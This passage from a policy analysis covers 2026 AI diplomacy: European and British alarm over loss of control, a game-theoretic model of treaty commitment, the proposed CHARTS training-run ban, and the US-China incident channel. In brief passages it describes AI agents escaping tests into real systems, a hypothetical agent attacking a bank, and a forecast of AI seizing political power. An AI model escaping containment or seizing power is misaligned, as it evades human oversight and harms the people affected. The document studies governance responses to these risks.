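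Europe also had concerns about control, but they came more from national leaders than from the EU as a body. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of eight member states, including Germany and Spain, signed the September statement. On 9 November, France, Finland, the Netherlands, three other countries and ten companies signed a declaration in which they named "loss of control" as a risk and promised common methods for evaluating frontier models. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, does not list the Commission, Britain or Singapore as signatories.

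The EU's reaction to Mythos raised attention to cyberattacks and even more to dependence on American companies. It was not a risk-awareness moment.

### Which explanation fits best

Three differences between these governments might explain why Britain's leader sounded the most alarmed.

| | Singapore | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capacity in government | Cybersecurity agency, unable to test Mythos | Institute that tested Mythos in April and May | Cybersecurity agency, without effective access on 1 July |
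| Exposure to attack | Major financial centre, no comparable attack cited in May | Attack on a large government department in November | Same common software, no single attack behind its response |
| Leading AI companies at home | None | Google DeepMind, owned by an American company | Mistral, some way behind the frontier |
| Main concern by November | Cyberattacks, then human control | Loss of control and cyberattacks | Dependence and cyberattacks |

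Exposure to attack explains the least about the three responses. Britain, Singapore and the European Union all depend on software in which Mythos had found flaws, and Singapore told its operators to prepare without waiting for a disaster. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions probably made Burnham's warning more urgent, and it helps explain the cybersecurity measures. But he had planned a global agreement two months earlier, and the directors' central warning was about AI building AI.

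Whether a country has leading AI companies explains its government's power over them better than it explains how frightened its government is. The US government could restrict Anthropic with a letter, whereas Singapore and the EU had to ask for access. Governments without such companies also have more reason to fear being cut off, which fits the European reaction and Kendall's speech. Britain is a difficult case because Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company. Burnham's alarm doesn't look like an attempt to protect DeepMind.

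Technical capacity is the explanation that fits best. Burnham's warning came directly from the AI Security Institute, and a government without its own researchers would find it hard to judge details such as the limits of current safety techniques. The institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to ABC News. But the institute had already tested Mythos in April, when ministers talked mainly about leverage. Capacity seems to have mattered once worrying evidence had built up and a new prime minister wanted to hear it. It also isn't necessary for concern, because Wong called for human control two months before Burnham's testimony without being able to test the model that had started the discussion.

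Three cases can suggest an explanation but not establish it. Britain also differs from the others because it has a new leader and the G20 presidency, either of which could have made AI a higher priority. Its technical capacity is hard to separate from its access to American models, since the institute could not have tested Mythos without Anthropic's cooperation. The EU is not a country, and its members keep much of the responsibility for national security. A better test would add governments such as Canada and Japan, and compare what their officials knew about the July incidents with what they did next.

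The timing is better evidence of how alarm spreads. The September signatories cited incidents and the warnings of scientists and executives. They can't have taken their concern about control from the White House, because the day after the statement appeared, Trump told the UN that warnings about AI safety were a hoax. As in the older cases, visible events seem to have done more to spread alarm than another government's caution. Europeans mainly took the clearest example of American caution in 2026 as a sign that Washington could switch off their AI.

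## From shared alarm to an agreement

Even if policy elites in Washington and Beijing both came to fear losing control of AI, they might act too late or decide that AI's benefits justified the risk. They might also both want an agreement but fail to reach one because neither could be sure the other would keep it.

### Why two worried governments may not reach a deal

The political scientist James Fearon examined a similar failure in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is so costly that both sides would usually prefer some settlement to fighting, and Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side knows more than its opponent about its own strength and resolve, and can gain by bluffing. Another is the commitment problem. Even if a settlement suits both sides today, one side has good reason not to sign if the other would later gain by breaking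 it and no higher authority can prevent that.

The table below applies this to a promise not to carry out dangerous training runs. Each country can secretly keep or break the promise. The numbers are invented. The American result comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | China keeps the promise | China breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps the promise | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States breaks the promise | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

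The United States and China each do better if both keep the promise than if both break it. But each gains a point by breaking it, whatever the other does. Each government can work this out about the other, so both break the promise and end up with 2 points each. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, and the threat of retaliation may lead them to keep their promises. That threat is weaker for AI if one successful violation could give a country a lasting lead.

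Inspections can make breaking the promise worth less than keeping it. Suppose that inspectors catch a violation with probability *p*, and that the other country then abandons the agreement, so the violator gets 2 points instead of 4. Breaking the promise is now worth an average of 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*, which is less than the 3 points for keeping it if *p* is above 50 percent. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation.

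Fear can make an agreement easier or harder, depending on what officials are afraid of. If an alarming event mainly convinces them that AI is powerful, they will put more value on their country being the only one to have it. Suppose being the only one to break the promise is now worth 6 instead of 4. The inspectors then need to catch more than 75 percent of violations, because 6(1 − *p*) + 2*p* has to fall below 3. If the governments can't arrange such thorough inspections, each has more reason than before to hurry. Alarm can speed up a race this way, as it did in the United States after Sputnik.

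Officials who think nobody, including their own engineers, could control the new system see less to gain from building it. Suppose each country values both keeping the promise not to build it at 3, breaking the promise alone at only 2, both breaking it at 1, and keeping it while the other breaks it at 0. Each country now prefers to keep the promise if it expects the other to do so, because 3 is better than 2. It would still break the promise if it thought the other had already done so, because 1 is better than 0. Such governments mainly need reassurance that the other will keep the promise, which is easier to provide than a threat strong enough to deter a government determined to cheat.

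In 2026 officials in both countries mostly feared cyberattacks, and each government had reason to fear the other's models, so their situation was closer to the harder version of the problem.

### CHARTS and the chance of serious talks

Guest's proposed agreement, "Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards" (CHARTS), would have to solve the harder form of the commitment problem. It would ban dangerous training runs, but nobody can directly measure how likely a run is to produce AI that its makers can't control. The ban would therefore rely on proxies, such as the size of a run or the use of riskier methods like reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results.

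Inspectors would visit data centres, mechanisms built into AI chips would record how companies used them, and a dedicated institution would probably oversee both. Members might also have to stop AI chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching countries outside the agreement, because otherwise a company could move a forbidden training run abroad.

Guest thought it about 90 percent likely that CHARTS would need a risk-awareness moment among policy elites in the United States or China, and about 60 percent likely that it would need one among the general public in at least one of the two countries. CHARTS would be easiest to negotiate if both groups in both countries had such moments.

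The format of the negotiations matters too. Guest gave about a 50 percent chance that the best format was for the United States to agree informally with its main allies on what they wanted, then negotiate with China. China would probably not want a deal that left out an American ally, such as Britain, that could build advanced AI itself. Guest gave talks between only the United States and China a 30 percent chance of being the best format, mainly because the allies might be hard to coordinate.

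Guest was pessimistic about agreements led by other countries, since those countries have no good way to make either power join. That is a problem for the "Manchester Compact" that Britain wants from its G20 presidency, although both powers belong to the G20 and would at least take part in the talks.

Guest then estimated the chance of serious negotiations after risk-awareness moments among policy elites and the public in both countries. Guest gave a 60 percent chance that the United States and some allies would agree informally on what to seek, and a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would follow if they did. Multiplying these gives 42 percent, which Guest rounded to 40.

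The first figure was as high as 60 percent because it assumed that everyone already accepted that the risk was high. Distrust of China, the burden of the rules and reluctance to be bound by them kept it from being higher. The second figure was 70 percent because the countries would have overcome many obstacles by then. The main remaining danger was that one of them would refuse adequate inspections.

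Guest used "serious" to mean that the parties were so determined to succeed that they eventually would, unless a catastrophe came first. The estimate also depends on at least ten AI governance specialists working mainly on the agreement and accepting some damage to their credibility. Guest looked for data on how often proposed agreements succeed and found none, so both figures are personal judgements. They don't apply to the 2026 talks, because neither country had yet had a risk-awareness moment about loss of control.

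### How long negotiations take

To estimate how long the negotiations would last, Guest took a weighted average of five groups of past agreements.

| Type of agreement | Weight | Average time in years | Contribution in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
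| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |

The contributions add up to an average of about 4.5 years. More than 40 percent of that comes from the nuclear inspection agreements, and without them the average would be 3.3 years. Guest also measured these agreements differently, from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its inspection agreement took effect. They are still worth including because CHARTS would depend on inspections, and these agreements show how slowly governments can accept inspections.

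The groups also overlap. SALT 1, the first limit on American and Soviet long-range missiles, belongs to two of them, and the last group is part of the one above it. The data include only concluded agreements, so the average leaves out talks that dragged on for years and failed.

Guest adjusted the average to about four years from the risk-awareness moments to a signature, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between two and eight. Guest shortened it mainly because frightened leaders would hurry. Guest also thought that language models might help negotiators find compromises and that specialists could prepare in advance. However, AI is somewhat harder to monitor than missiles, and international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War, which could lengthen the process.

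Guest estimated a 70 percent chance that countries would be following the agreement, at least informally, within six months of signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a reason not to count on this. Governments signed it in January 1993, but it did not take effect until April 1997.

### Whether there would be enough time

Guest did not estimate how long the world would have between the risk-awareness moments and the point when an agreement would be too late. Guest did imagine a roughly lognormal distribution for how long talks would take, with half the typical time as likely as twice the typical time. If the midpoint is four years, talks are as likely to take two years as eight, so the time available could decide whether an agreement comes soon enough.

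| Years available after the moments | Chance that serious talks finish in time | Chance of an agreement, including the 40% chance of serious talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 70% | 28% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% |

With three years available, raising the chance of serious talks from 40 to 60 percent would increase the chance of an agreement from 10 to 15 percent. Two extra years would increase it to 28 percent. On these numbers, becoming alarmed earlier or developing AI more slowly would help more than a large improvement in diplomacy.

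The Bristol forecaster tried to answer the question Guest had left open, and estimated at least a 40 percent chance that there would be time to put CHARTS into practice before it stopped being useful. The forecaster had guessed that talks would take one or two years but deferred to Guest's estimate of four, then allowed another six to twelve months for inspections to start working.

The deadline depended on the arrival of "transformative AI", which the forecaster defined as software that could raise the world's economic growth from 2 or 3 percent a year to more than 20 percent. CHARTS might become useless in any of three ways:

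- Economies come to depend so heavily on AI that governments can't afford to restrict it. The forecaster gave this a 60 to 80 percent chance of happening before transformative AI, probably about two years before.
- AI becomes so efficient that controlling chips no longer limits it. The forecaster gave this a 20 to 40 percent chance, within two years of transformative AI on either side.
- AI systems take political power, which the forecaster considered more than 80 percent likely within a year of transformative AI.

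Suppose both countries had the necessary moments at the end of 2026. Four years of talks and up to a year of setting up inspections would take until some time in 2031. If economic dependence closes the window for an agreement two years before transformative AI, the agreement would be in time only if transformative AI arrived in the second half of 2033 or later. Under the forecaster's own guess for how long the talks would take, the earliest arrival date that would leave enough time is in 2030 or 2031.

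The forecaster thought there would plausibly be time because a review of forecasts, all from 2023 or earlier, had put the median date for transformative AI at 2045. AI has since advanced much faster than that median would suggest, so the 40 percent estimate now looks too high unless governments negotiate far more quickly than they did over nuclear weapons.

### Side payments and chips

Alarm in a single country might save some of that time. Guest expected it could be enough for an agreement because the worried country could pay the other to join, as richer countries did when they paid for China to give up ozone-destroying chemicals. To use invented figures, suppose CHARTS would cost an unworried China $50 billion a year in lost growth and would be worth $200 billion a year to a frightened United States. Any yearly payment between those amounts would leave both countries better off.

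The payment would have to come in instalments, because if China received everything at once, it would have little reason to keep to the agreement afterwards. Inspections would also have to be more reliable than between two governments that both feared AI, because fear would not restrain an unworried government.

China's clearest request is for the United States to end its controls on AI chips, which Chinese officials raised at the Geneva talks in 2024. This has led to a dispute over whether the United States should allow chip sales in exchange for safety commitments. The trade is attractive because it would give China something it wants without requiring American public spending. But the training runs that CHARTS would ban depend mainly on computing power, and China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed.

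The United States could reduce this risk by renting China computing time in data centres abroad, which it could cut off after a violation, or by selling only chips with built-in monitoring. China would have to rely on American goodwill for a technology it considers vital, and might suspect that the monitoring was for spying. It would therefore value either offer much less than an end to the controls.

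Other possible concessions have opponents too. The Heritage Foundation's *The Trump–Xi Summit* (2026) urges Trump to avoid any result that would weaken American leverage, which would probably rule out a concession on chips. In September, another Heritage Foundation brief (2026) opposed using decisions about Taiwan, including arms sales, as leverage in any negotiation with Beijing.

Tariffs may be the most practical option, because a government can lower them in stages and raise them again. The two countries arranged a reciprocal $30 billion tariff reduction in September, at the same summit where they agreed to discuss AI, but there is no sign that either offered trade benefits in return for limits on AI.

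### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The first results came from Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, after which China announced a new government dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the summit had produced few major new deals and later meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

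Expectations were modest over the summer. In July the consultant Paul Triolo thought the governments would try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model" (the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Such a definition would be useful because a ban on dangerous training runs has to specify which models it covers. Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand after forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, Asia Times (2026) reported.

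On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip controls were not discussed. The system would cover incidents that threaten national security, and Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

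China accepted within a week. Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results. The Chinese list (*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, People's Daily Online, 2026) includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

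The American text closely matches the Chinese one, except that it uses the term "super intelligence", or "SI", throughout. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text and explains that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list only mentions "AI". Neither text defines an incident, so American officials might think the channel is only for exceptionally powerful systems, while Chinese officials expect to hear about ordinary ones too.

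CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the September summit, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year.

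The accounts of that meeting differ more than those from September. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes neither leader on guardrails. Xi asked for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account also does not make clear whether the AI dialogue held the exchange planned for that month. Trump warned on the same day that regulation could hamper innovation, so the "minimum guardrails" are weak evidence that either country had accepted a limit.

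On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. The agreement he described is broader than the Lima commitment of 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But both governments included the Lima commitment in their official accounts, whereas Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention military decisions.

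Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the new understanding as meaning that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. This is narrower than the literal meaning, which would rule out any weapon that picks its own targets and would be a large concession for either military.

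Competition over chips continued throughout. The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new restrictions among possible strains on the improved relationship. American officials may see no contradiction in discussing accidents while trying to stay ahead, but the timing of the restrictions probably strengthened the suspicion in Beijing that American talk of safety is tied to efforts to hold China back.

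### How far this is from CHARTS

| What CHARTS would require | What the two governments had announced by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A ban on dangerous training runs | No limits on training, and "minimum guardrails" without published details |
| A shared test of which runs are dangerous | An American expectation that they would exchange testing methods |
| Inspections and monitoring of chips | Nothing |
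| An institution to check compliance | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Joint controls on chip exports to other countries | American controls on exports to China |

These results are closer to the hotline of 1963 than to an arms treaty. None is extreme, so governments could have agreed to them without a risk-awareness moment in either country. They also avoid the commitment problem almost entirely. A government that reports an incident gives up little that its rival could exploit, which helps explain why the two sides agreed on the incident channel within days of the American proposal. Governments can't be expected to agree on a ban on training runs as quickly.

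### The case for narrow talks, and the case against

Supporters of narrow talks think governments can cooperate on particular dangers without trusting each other. MacCarthy and Schonander apply this argument to the most urgent AI risks, and Xiao Qian argues that Washington and Beijing can build AI safety despite their distrust. Before the summits, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment encouraged Trump and Xi to start a conversation on AI that was previously impossible. The talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University are a modest precedent, since they have lasted through hostile periods.

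The incident channel shows what such talks could achieve. An AI agent could plausibly escape from an American company's test and break into a Chinese bank, since several companies' models entered real systems during tests in 2026. Chinese officials would see an attack from an American network and might retaliate. With a working channel, American officials could explain within an hour what had happened and send technical details to help the bank stop the agent. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

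Chinese officials would still have to believe the explanation, since a government behind a real attack could give the same one. American officials could make it more convincing by shutting the agent down and sharing its records. Someone in Beijing also has to answer the call, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel's value will therefore depend on regular use and on who staffs it, neither of which the September texts specify.

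The Heritage Foundation is more sceptical about dealing with Beijing in general. It accepts limited cooperation that serves American interests without compromising national security, and it wanted Trump to treat the May summit as a "compliance checkpoint" rather than a reset. For AI, this would mean checking whether China keeps small promises before considering larger ones. That rule is reasonable for anything involving chips or secrets, but it is a weaker objection to the incident channel, which the United States could leave with almost no loss. Exchanging testing methods is riskier because a detailed test for dangerous abilities can show others how to develop them, so officials would need to withhold some of the most sensitive methods.

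Small agreements could well also make leaders think they have dealt with the problem. A president who can point to a dialogue and a hotline may feel less pressure to restrict training runs, and campaigners may find it harder to argue that nothing has happened. But refusing to talk would not make CHARTS any more likely. The better safeguard is to judge the talks by whether they produce what a larger agreement would need, such as shared definitions, tested inspection methods and officials who know each other.

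### What people can prepare in advance

If a large agreement becomes possible, negotiators may have only a few years, so work that they can finish beforehand is especially valuable. Guest's highest priority was developing and testing ways to monitor how companies use computing power. CHARTS could not work without them, and they would also be useful for national rules and for agreements between companies.

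Shavit (2023) describes one such system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each AI chip occasionally stores a small record of the model it is training. The company training the model keeps a fuller record of the whole run. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check whether the run the company reports could have produced the records they find. Governments also track chip sales, so that nobody can assemble a large hidden supply.

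Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every chip. If a forbidden run uses 1 percent of a country's AI chips, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one from the run is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A sample of 138 gives a 75 percent chance, which is about what the harder version of the commitment problem required, and a sample of 300 gives 95 percent. This works only for chips that the inspectors know about and can reach, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

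Companies and governments could start on some of this without a treaty. Chipmakers could build in the monitoring voluntarily, and governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Governments could also create the inspection body before they agree on a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, more than a decade before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty it now helps to enforce. Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts could practise joint inspections on models that nobody considers dangerous.

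Guest also thought that smaller commitments, for example on autonomous weapons, could build trust if countries kept them. The understanding announced after Shenzhen would be a good place to start. Officials could specify which military decisions need a human, and what that person must know and be able to stop.

In 2023 Guest thought that about eight of the roughly 100 people working on AI governance for the sake of the long-term future should concentrate on international agreements. They would mainly do research, draft proposals and watch for opportunities. A serious attempt to get CHARTS would need 20 to 30 people, which Guest thought worthwhile only if much of the field would join. The 2026 meetings were an opportunity for smaller proposals, such as a definition of a reportable incident, that officials could adopt even if they did not fear losing control of AI.
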